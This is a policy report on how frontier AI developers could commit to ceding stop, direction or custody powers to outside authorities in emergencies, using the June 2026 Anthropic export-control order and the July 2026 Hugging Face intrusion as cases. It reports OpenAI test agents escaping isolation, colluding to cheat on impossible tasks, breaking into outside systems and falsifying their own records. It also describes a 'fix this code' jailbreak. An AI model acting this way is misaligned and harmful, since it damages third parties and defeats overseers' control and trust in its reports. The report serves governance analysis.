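# How AI developers could commit to hand control to outside authorities in an emergency

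## What a developer could hand over, and in what form

In a handover commitment, an AI company agrees before any emergency that if a stated condition (the trigger) is met, an outside body (the receiving authority) will make certain decisions about the company's models. The receiving authority could be a ministry, a specialist regulator or an international institution. The companies concerned are frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train and run the most capable general-purpose AI models. The emergencies include a model helping attackers make a biological weapon or break into critical networks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operator's intentions and nobody can readily correct or stop it.

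As of late 2026, the decisions a developer could hand over rest almost entirely with the companies. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt escalators, chemical plants, trains and now AI systems, found no American law written for AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. It also found no frontier developer whose published safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

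### From training to release

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Developers usually train the model first on large amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for completing tasks such as fixing bugs in software. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model to produce outputs or actions, which is called inference.

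Developers test a model during and after training. Staff measure whether it has dangerous abilities and try jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. The results are provisional. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats a single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools and methods may later get more out of the same model.

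Employees often use a model for research, coding and testing before its public release. This internal use can carry its own risks, since the model may have access to code and networks that no customer can reach. Deployment begins when the developer opens the model to outside users, normally while keeping the weights on servers it controls. Some developers publish the weights instead, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025. Nobody can withdraw the model after that, as Just Security points out, and the developer would have little control left to hand over.

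Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions on development and deployment, based on the company's own risk assessments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve a decision to go ahead if Anthropic justifies it partly on the ground that its model adds little to the risk that rivals already create.

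Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the outcome. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It is unclear how much the board committee could do in practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has fought OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release.

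Some decisions cannot wait for a committee. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring of the company's training runs and tests. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. So the person who stops a frontier model may be an engineer on call. An outside authority would have to join this process or replace part of it.

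### Six decisions that could pass to an outsider

From the mildest to the most drastic, a developer could cede these decisions:

1. Limiting access. The model stays available, but to fewer people or for fewer tasks. Anthropic did this to itself in June 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got Claude Fable 5, the same model behind filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker one. An outside authority could decide who belongs in which group.

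2. Suspending deployment. Outside users lose the model altogether, while the developer may go on using it. A limit on access can turn into a suspension by accident: the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline applied only to foreign nationals, but Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and so withdrew the models from everyone.

3. Halting internal use. OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, and later restored limited access, as the company relates in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). This power reaches risks that a suspension of deployment misses. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test, and an order to close the public service would not have stopped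 them.

4. Halting a training run. By August 2026 OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The company reported great cost and delay to its research from the wider security work.

5. Directing staff. The authority tells the company's engineers what to do while they keep the systems running, for instance which safeguard to build or which records to preserve.

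6. Taking custody of the weights. The authority gains physical or legal possession of the model itself.

This order is approximate, because a developer whose researchers depend on the company's own models might find it harder to stop using them internally for a month than to lose some of its customers for that time.

The first four decisions are all forms of stop power, which is only the power to order that a model be slowed, suspended or shut down. An authority can use it with fairly little technical knowledge, because the company's own staff carry out the order. That makes it the easiest power to cede and to limit. It still needs to be used carefully, and Perez compares it to shutting down a chemical plant, which can cause the release operators want to prevent if done abruptly. Perez also warns that when an AI system is stopped at one point, its activity may continue elsewhere.

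Direction power matters when an emergency requires work as well as a halt. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A regulator with stop power could have ordered the pause. But it could hardly have reviewed the workloads without instructing the people who had built the systems, and it would then have shared responsibility for their mistakes.

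Giving an authority custody of the model's weights would address a different worry, that the company cannot or will not keep the model secure. But seizing one copy of the weights does not affect any others, so an authority that wanted to prevent the model's use would have to find every copy. An authority that wanted to run the model would need data centres and specialists. Partial custody may also be possible. OpenAI lists encryption and approval by several people among the protections for its unreleased weights, so an authority could perhaps hold one of the necessary approvals while the weights stay with the company.

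### Promise, contract and statute

A developer can bind itself, or a legislature can bind it, and the form matters most on the day the company says no.

The weakest form is a public promise. If the company breaks it, the authority can protest, employees can resign and customers can leave, but the promise alone doesn't give the authority power to compel the company to act. The company can also rewrite the promise before an emergency. Anthropic, for example, calls its safety policy voluntary, and its board can approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety, and adopted more flexible responses instead.

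A company cannot normally change a contract without the other party's agreement. The contract could name the receiving authority, define the trigger and set a penalty for refusal. If the company refused anyway, the authority would have to go to court for damages or an order to perform, and damages are little use while a dangerous system is running. It is also unclear whether a company can legally bind itself to give up control. The nearest existing arrangements commit companies to much less. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test unreleased models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). There is no sign that the center also gained a right to halt anything. Yet voluntary agreements can still affect what a company does when a government applies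 pressure. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request and under protest, although the agreements behind the request were voluntary.

A statute does not depend on the company's consent. A company that refuses to comply breaks the law, and the authority can seek fines or a court order, or act directly, depending on how legislators write the statute. Both leading American developers have asked for legislation of some kind. Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers answer to a government agency with authority to act on the results of safety tests. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* states that the world needs more than voluntary commitments. Existing law requires much less than a handover. Three American states have passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a proposal from an advocacy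 group. But Perez finds that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, and give no one the power to interrupt a system.

The forms can also support one another. A statute may give a regulator the power to order a halt, but that power may be ineffective if the company has never built the means to carry one out, or if nobody knows whom to call in an emergency. A developer could promise to build those means and name a contact who can be reached at any hour, even before such a law exists.

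### Why commit before the emergency

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that officials in a crisis have little time and should not have to negotiate from scratch. It cites the protection of the ozone layer, where negotiators had drafted an amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before governments agreed to adopt it in 2016. For AI, the institute recommends national emergency powers that start automatically when defined triggers are met and allow temporary restrictions on operations, subject to judicial limits. Even two days of negotiation would be slow compared with the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its own teams.

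A trigger drafted early may describe the wrong danger a year later, because AI changes faster than refrigerants do. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that the threshold had been hard to put into workable terms.

The other reason is that a company has the strongest incentive to resist just when the commitment matters. A halt then costs revenue and may lose the company its lead, the evidence is probably incomplete, and the managers may sincerely believe that their rivals are more dangerous than their own company. Anthropic makes a version of this last argument, saying that if one developer pauses while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. One of its board members, quoted by Semafor, described the new policy as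 a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. A handover commitment is likewise useful only to the extent that the company can't get out of it when it wants to.

Anthropic's argument counts against a handover commitment by a single company, but it seems weaker here than against an open-ended pause. This is because an emergency handover is meant to be short, and the receiving authority could give competitors the same order if it had the power to do so, although one developer's promise could not give it that power.

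Agreeing terms early also serves developers' own interests, because without agreed terms they may get an order that officials have improvised. Anthropic contested the June 2026 order but, in Perez's account, accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

One argument against handing over control is that authorities make mistakes too. If they stop a model over a weak warning, hospitals, drug researchers and network defenders lose a useful tool. A government could also use a safety power to punish a company it dislikes. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds that as Washington gains leverage over releases, users may turn to openly released models, particularly Chinese ones, that seem less subject to its discretion. These objections are stronger against vague triggers and unlimited powers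 than against a narrow, time-limited power to stop a model.

### How it differs from licensing and nationalisation

A licensing system requires a developer to get permission for every covered model at all times, whereas a handover commitment lets the developer decide for itself until the trigger occurs. Perez notes that the US executive order on AI of June 2026 says its provisions on frontier models do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. ARI proposes both standing safety standards and a separate emergency power, which the government could use when the standards can't keep up with an imminent threat. A court would promptly review its use.

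Nationalisation transfers the company, or its essential assets, to the state. The Cairo Review describes a continuum that runs from reporting duties, through conditions on release and close integration with defence agencies, to formal seizure. After seizure, the government is itself the developer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers such a case, a single American project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. The proposal includes thresholds at which work must halt and a board with legal authority from Congress to refuse new training runs. Those safeguards would limit a project the state already runs, whereas a handover commitment leaves the company in private hands and temporarily removes certain decisions from its control.

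These powers can be hard to tell apart. A suspension that an authority renews every month amounts to refusing a licence, and taking custody of the weights with no route back is close to expropriation. A return condition keeps an emergency power temporary by stating the test that must be met before control goes back to the developer. Drafters tend to leave this condition out. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping and none fully specified when operation may resume.

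Banking, public health and industrial accidents all have older arrangements of this kind, and they differ from AI in obvious ways. Five questions make the cases comparable:

- Who decides? This covers the receiving authority, and also who may overrule it.
- On what trigger? An event that anyone can observe is harder to dispute than a forecast of harm, but it may come too late.
- What power passes? It may be stop power, direction power, custody or some mixture, and it may cover one model or the whole company.
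- How does anyone check compliance? A public service visibly goes dark, while a training run in a private data centre does not. One possible answer is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee.
- How does control return? Someone has to judge whether the danger has passed, and the company that wants its model back will often hold most of the evidence.

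## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. Officials then decided when the company could bring them back. This is the clearest case so far of a government deciding whether a frontier model stays available, though it did not involve a handover commitment. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

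### Three days on the market

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to selected cyber-defenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and the government had not objected.

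On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic kept both models online.

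The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21pm and took effect immediately. It barred access by foreign nationals anywhere in the world. This included citizens of allied countries, people in the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so all of them had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm.

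Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Officials had in effect used a rule about foreigners to suspend deployment, probably because export law gave them no direct way to order it.

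### The dispute over the evidence

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly made the government's case. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. A US official told Axios that the government had also run its own tests. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, later told a congressional committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global 2026).

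Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

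Fable 5 had blocked such ordinary work because of its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and stop dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to refuse many requests that were probably harmless. This created a safety margin, so a user who got slightly past the filter would reach only harmless material. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique fell within this margin.

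Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes her description of the experiment. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked the models to review it for security problems. After Fable 5 refused, the researchers asked the models to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris thought this was exactly the help defenders need. Other security experts wrote to the administration that rival models had the same issue.

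Anthropic seems to have the stronger argument about what the Amazon report demonstrated. Its comparison is specific enough for others to repeat, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose to show Moussouris the report. It is less clear what else the technique might have unlocked. The blogger thezvi raises, then rejects, the objection that a safeguard has still failed even if bypassing it produced nothing harmful. To settle the matter, he suggests taking real, unrepaired software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not, and testing whether somebody who doesn't know where to look can do the same through Fable 5 with the "fix this code" method.

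The government's reasons are hard to check because, as Perez notes, it disclosed no specific national-security finding. An administration official did tell Axios that other models were not national-security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. If that was the real reason, the two sides were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic was showing that the leak was small, while officials were worried about how powerful the model behind the safeguards was. Tests on weaker models could not address that concern.

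### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, and the National Security Agency (NSA) told Anthropic its changes were not good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic then made more fixes. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, reviewed line by line with government specialists how the models behave under stress.

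The main fix was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. When it detects that behaviour, it blocks the request and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that this stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging. The figure covers only one technique, and the company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, the case that there was an emergency looks weaker.

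Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. For this step the government relied on knowing who the users were. Fable 5, which anyone could use, had to wait until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored it worldwide the next day.

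The shutdown disrupted work even for people with no stake in the dispute. Developers found automated work frozen mid-task, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. The order could also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign employees might shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test the safeguards, was also foreign.

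### Whether the government had the legal power

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The government did not publish this one, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the department cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, which is an odd basis for a worldwide rule. The other is a statute that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

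A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends prompts and receives answers, and never sees the weights. The Harvard essay says that calling this a release is a considerable stretch. It notes that the rule on releases inside the country excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the controlled source code.

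Commerce could reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic has often complained about this practice, known as distillation. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority at least plausible, since some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they helped somebody build a cyber weapon. Yet in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because its members thought existing law did not cover it. On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court, while Anthropic complied and negotiated.

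President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the government no power to block a model and left its export powers unchanged. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the NSA would use to designate "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing and preclearance applies only to its section on frontier models, and a separate clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority.

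Officials nevertheless treated Anthropic as having broken the executive order. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), they complain that the company failed to "honor" it, although the framework it called for was not due until August. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues had told clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order set no penalties for companies that stayed out. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway. The agencies finished the framework on time, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

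Anthropic objected more to how the government had acted than to the idea of such a power. In its statement of 12 June, it accepted a statutory power to block unsafe deployments but said that the directive lacked the transparency, fairness, clarity and technical grounding that such a power would need. Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay proposing a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. That protection mattered to Anthropic because it was already fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court.

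### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request instead of an order. While Anthropic was still negotiating, the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

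OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved each one. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", but called the step the strongest path to wider availability within weeks.

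Perez notes that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary agreements behind the request with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. After CAISI did more testing, OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. When Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that companies alone decide when to release their models.

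The official was legally right, and OpenAI could have launched in June. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic after Anthropic turned down a request, and presumably took that into account. The episode suggests that a voluntary arrangement can delay a launch as long as the company believes the government could otherwise force a delay. If a court ruled that export controls do not cover access to a model, companies could more easily refuse similar requests.

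### Anthropic's four commitments of 30 June

When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the government. It described them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals.

| Commitment | What the government gets | What Anthropic still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | Whether and when to release |
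| Sharing information on safeguards | Notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, new safeguards to test, and threat reports before publication | Which findings are significant and how to respond |
| Joint research | Dedicated teams, computing power and expertise | How much to provide |
| A common industry standard | Help in developing a voluntary standard for frontier developers | Whether to follow it |

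The testing commitment gives the government access, and the safeguards commitment gives it mostly information. The other two offer resources and cooperation. Anthropic does not hand over any decision under the four commitments. The testing commitment comes closest, since officials who find a serious flaw before a launch can press the company to wait, but Anthropic does not promise to wait for their results or act on them. Anthropic may have privately agreed to more. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not explain what cooperation on releases would involve.

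Early testing probably would not have prevented the June crisis, because the government had already helped test Fable 5 before its launch. Sharing evidence faster might have helped more. On 12 June the two sides argued by telephone, under a 90-minute deadline, about a threat that officials had not described in writing.

### Who held the power, and on what terms

Lutnick acted as the receiving authority at the president's direction. Kessler told Congress that a letter of this kind does not need the approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments that export licences normally require. A court could in principle have overruled Lutnick, but only after the models had gone offline.

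No document had set out beforehand what would trigger such an order. An official said afterwards that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, which one person familiar with the matter called "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic protested that every model has narrow jailbreaks, so if one were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

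The government used stop power when it suspended deployment of the two models and barred some Anthropic employees from using them internally. It did not take custody of the weights or gain a formal right to direct staff. In practice, its power to keep the models offline also gave it influence over the design of the safeguards, because Anthropic had to keep changing them until the agencies were satisfied.

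Compliance with the main part of the order was easy to check because anyone with an account could see that Fable 5 was no longer available. It would have been much harder for an outsider to check whether foreign employees had stopped using the models inside the company.

The least defined part was how Anthropic would regain control. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", with no stated test for ending it, so Anthropic had to find out what would satisfy government agencies by offering fixes until they stopped rejecting them. Lutnick could impose the requirement alone, but lifting it took the approval of several agency heads, one after another. When he eased the restrictions on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the licence terms if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved users at any time.

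## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, whereas the June order had concerned two models that Anthropic had already released. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack and a week after the attack ended.

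### How the test spread to another company

An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. OpenAI tested how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws on a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The company switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

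Two accounts of what followed appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt count roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose launch OpenAI had delayed in June at the government's request.

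Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and used the board to pool their work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would produce information for the group.

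The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they had already recognised as impossible. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which was far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

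The agents reached the internet on 8 July. On Saturday 11 July they ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several clusters of the company's machines. They took login credentials, private data and source code.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days. But when it published the disclosure, the company still did not know which model had powered the attack.

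Hugging Face's defences may be only part of the reason the intrusion ended. According to Wijk and colleagues, activity against the company had already dropped sharply on 12 July, partly because many agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs. Hugging Face's response also didn't stop the OpenAI tests that the intrusion came from. On 19 July, agents in the same kind of test were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which set off the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests.

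### What an outside authority would have needed

An outside authority could have acted only if it had been told of the problem, and OpenAI had several warnings it could have passed on. In late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, where they found agents using an internal service to communicate and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service offline. Responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover, rebuilt the service and told its supplier about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again.

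OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says that the leaders of its incident response did not understand at the time how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI is the only source for this account, because the agreed scope of the METR and Redwood investigation excluded the company's own response. If the account is right, even a company with a duty to report might have told an authority only about a broken server.

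An authority that heard of the 27 June alert would have had two weeks to act before the attack. If it had heard only when the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, it would have had three days. A trigger that depended on harm outside the company would have left it only hours. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and the alert would still have gone to its own staff.

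The authority would also have had to know whom to order to stop. Hugging Face could tell law enforcement that it was under attack, but not by whom. OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave but did not know they had a victim. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. If both companies had reported to the same authority, that authority might have made the connection sooner.

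The research model had no outside users to cut off, so the authority would have needed power over OpenAI's internal use of it, and probably over its training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. An order limited to ExploitGym would have let OpenAI keep training the same model.

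Even an authority with the right powers would have had to wait for a full shutdown. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down all work on that family of research models, and it had locked away the weights. It stopped training and inference on the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. An authority that ordered a shutdown on 20 July would have waited nine days for full compliance, even from a company that was trying to comply, and would have had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing was still running. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests company-wide by type of task or agent.

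The outside investigation suggests how much work it takes to check a developer's word. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol. They revised their findings substantially after each return visit, when OpenAI gave them more data. They could not run the research model or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, though they say it removed almost nothing important to their conclusions. Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the scorer.

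### Longer delays in other cases

OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack nine days after the first break-in. It took up to eight weeks to discover another break-in, at a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending first tried another government body without success, then got into the portal at around 4 to 5am on 19 June, Australian time. It retrieved both public and non-public data, which the government says included no personal information.

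OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

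Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long", as Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports. He also said that an inquiry would examine why the country's own security agencies had missed the breach.

News of an event that apparently lasted about an hour took 83 days to reach the agency concerned, and each part of the delay calls for a different remedy. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, and only better monitoring could have shortened that. The company then waited another 29 days to send the email, a delay that a legal reporting deadline could have prevented. The nine days lost inside the Australian government show why a receiving authority needs a contact point that somebody is watching.

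No stop order could have come in time to prevent the Medicare agent's breach. But the breach happened about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so prompt notice would still have been useful. OpenAI, and any authority it told, would have learned that the company's internal agents could break into outside systems without being asked to.

How OpenAI classified such events may explain part of the delay. The company also faced criticism over agents that had targeted a German wiki, an incident it confirmed only after Reuters reported it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a company statement saying that it had historically treated misalignment, an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, "largely as a research question" for its publications. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it the day after tracing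 it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki incident for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so and argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez looked for a wider pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents using the same instructions. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. The data end in May 2026, so they do not include the Hugging Face attack.

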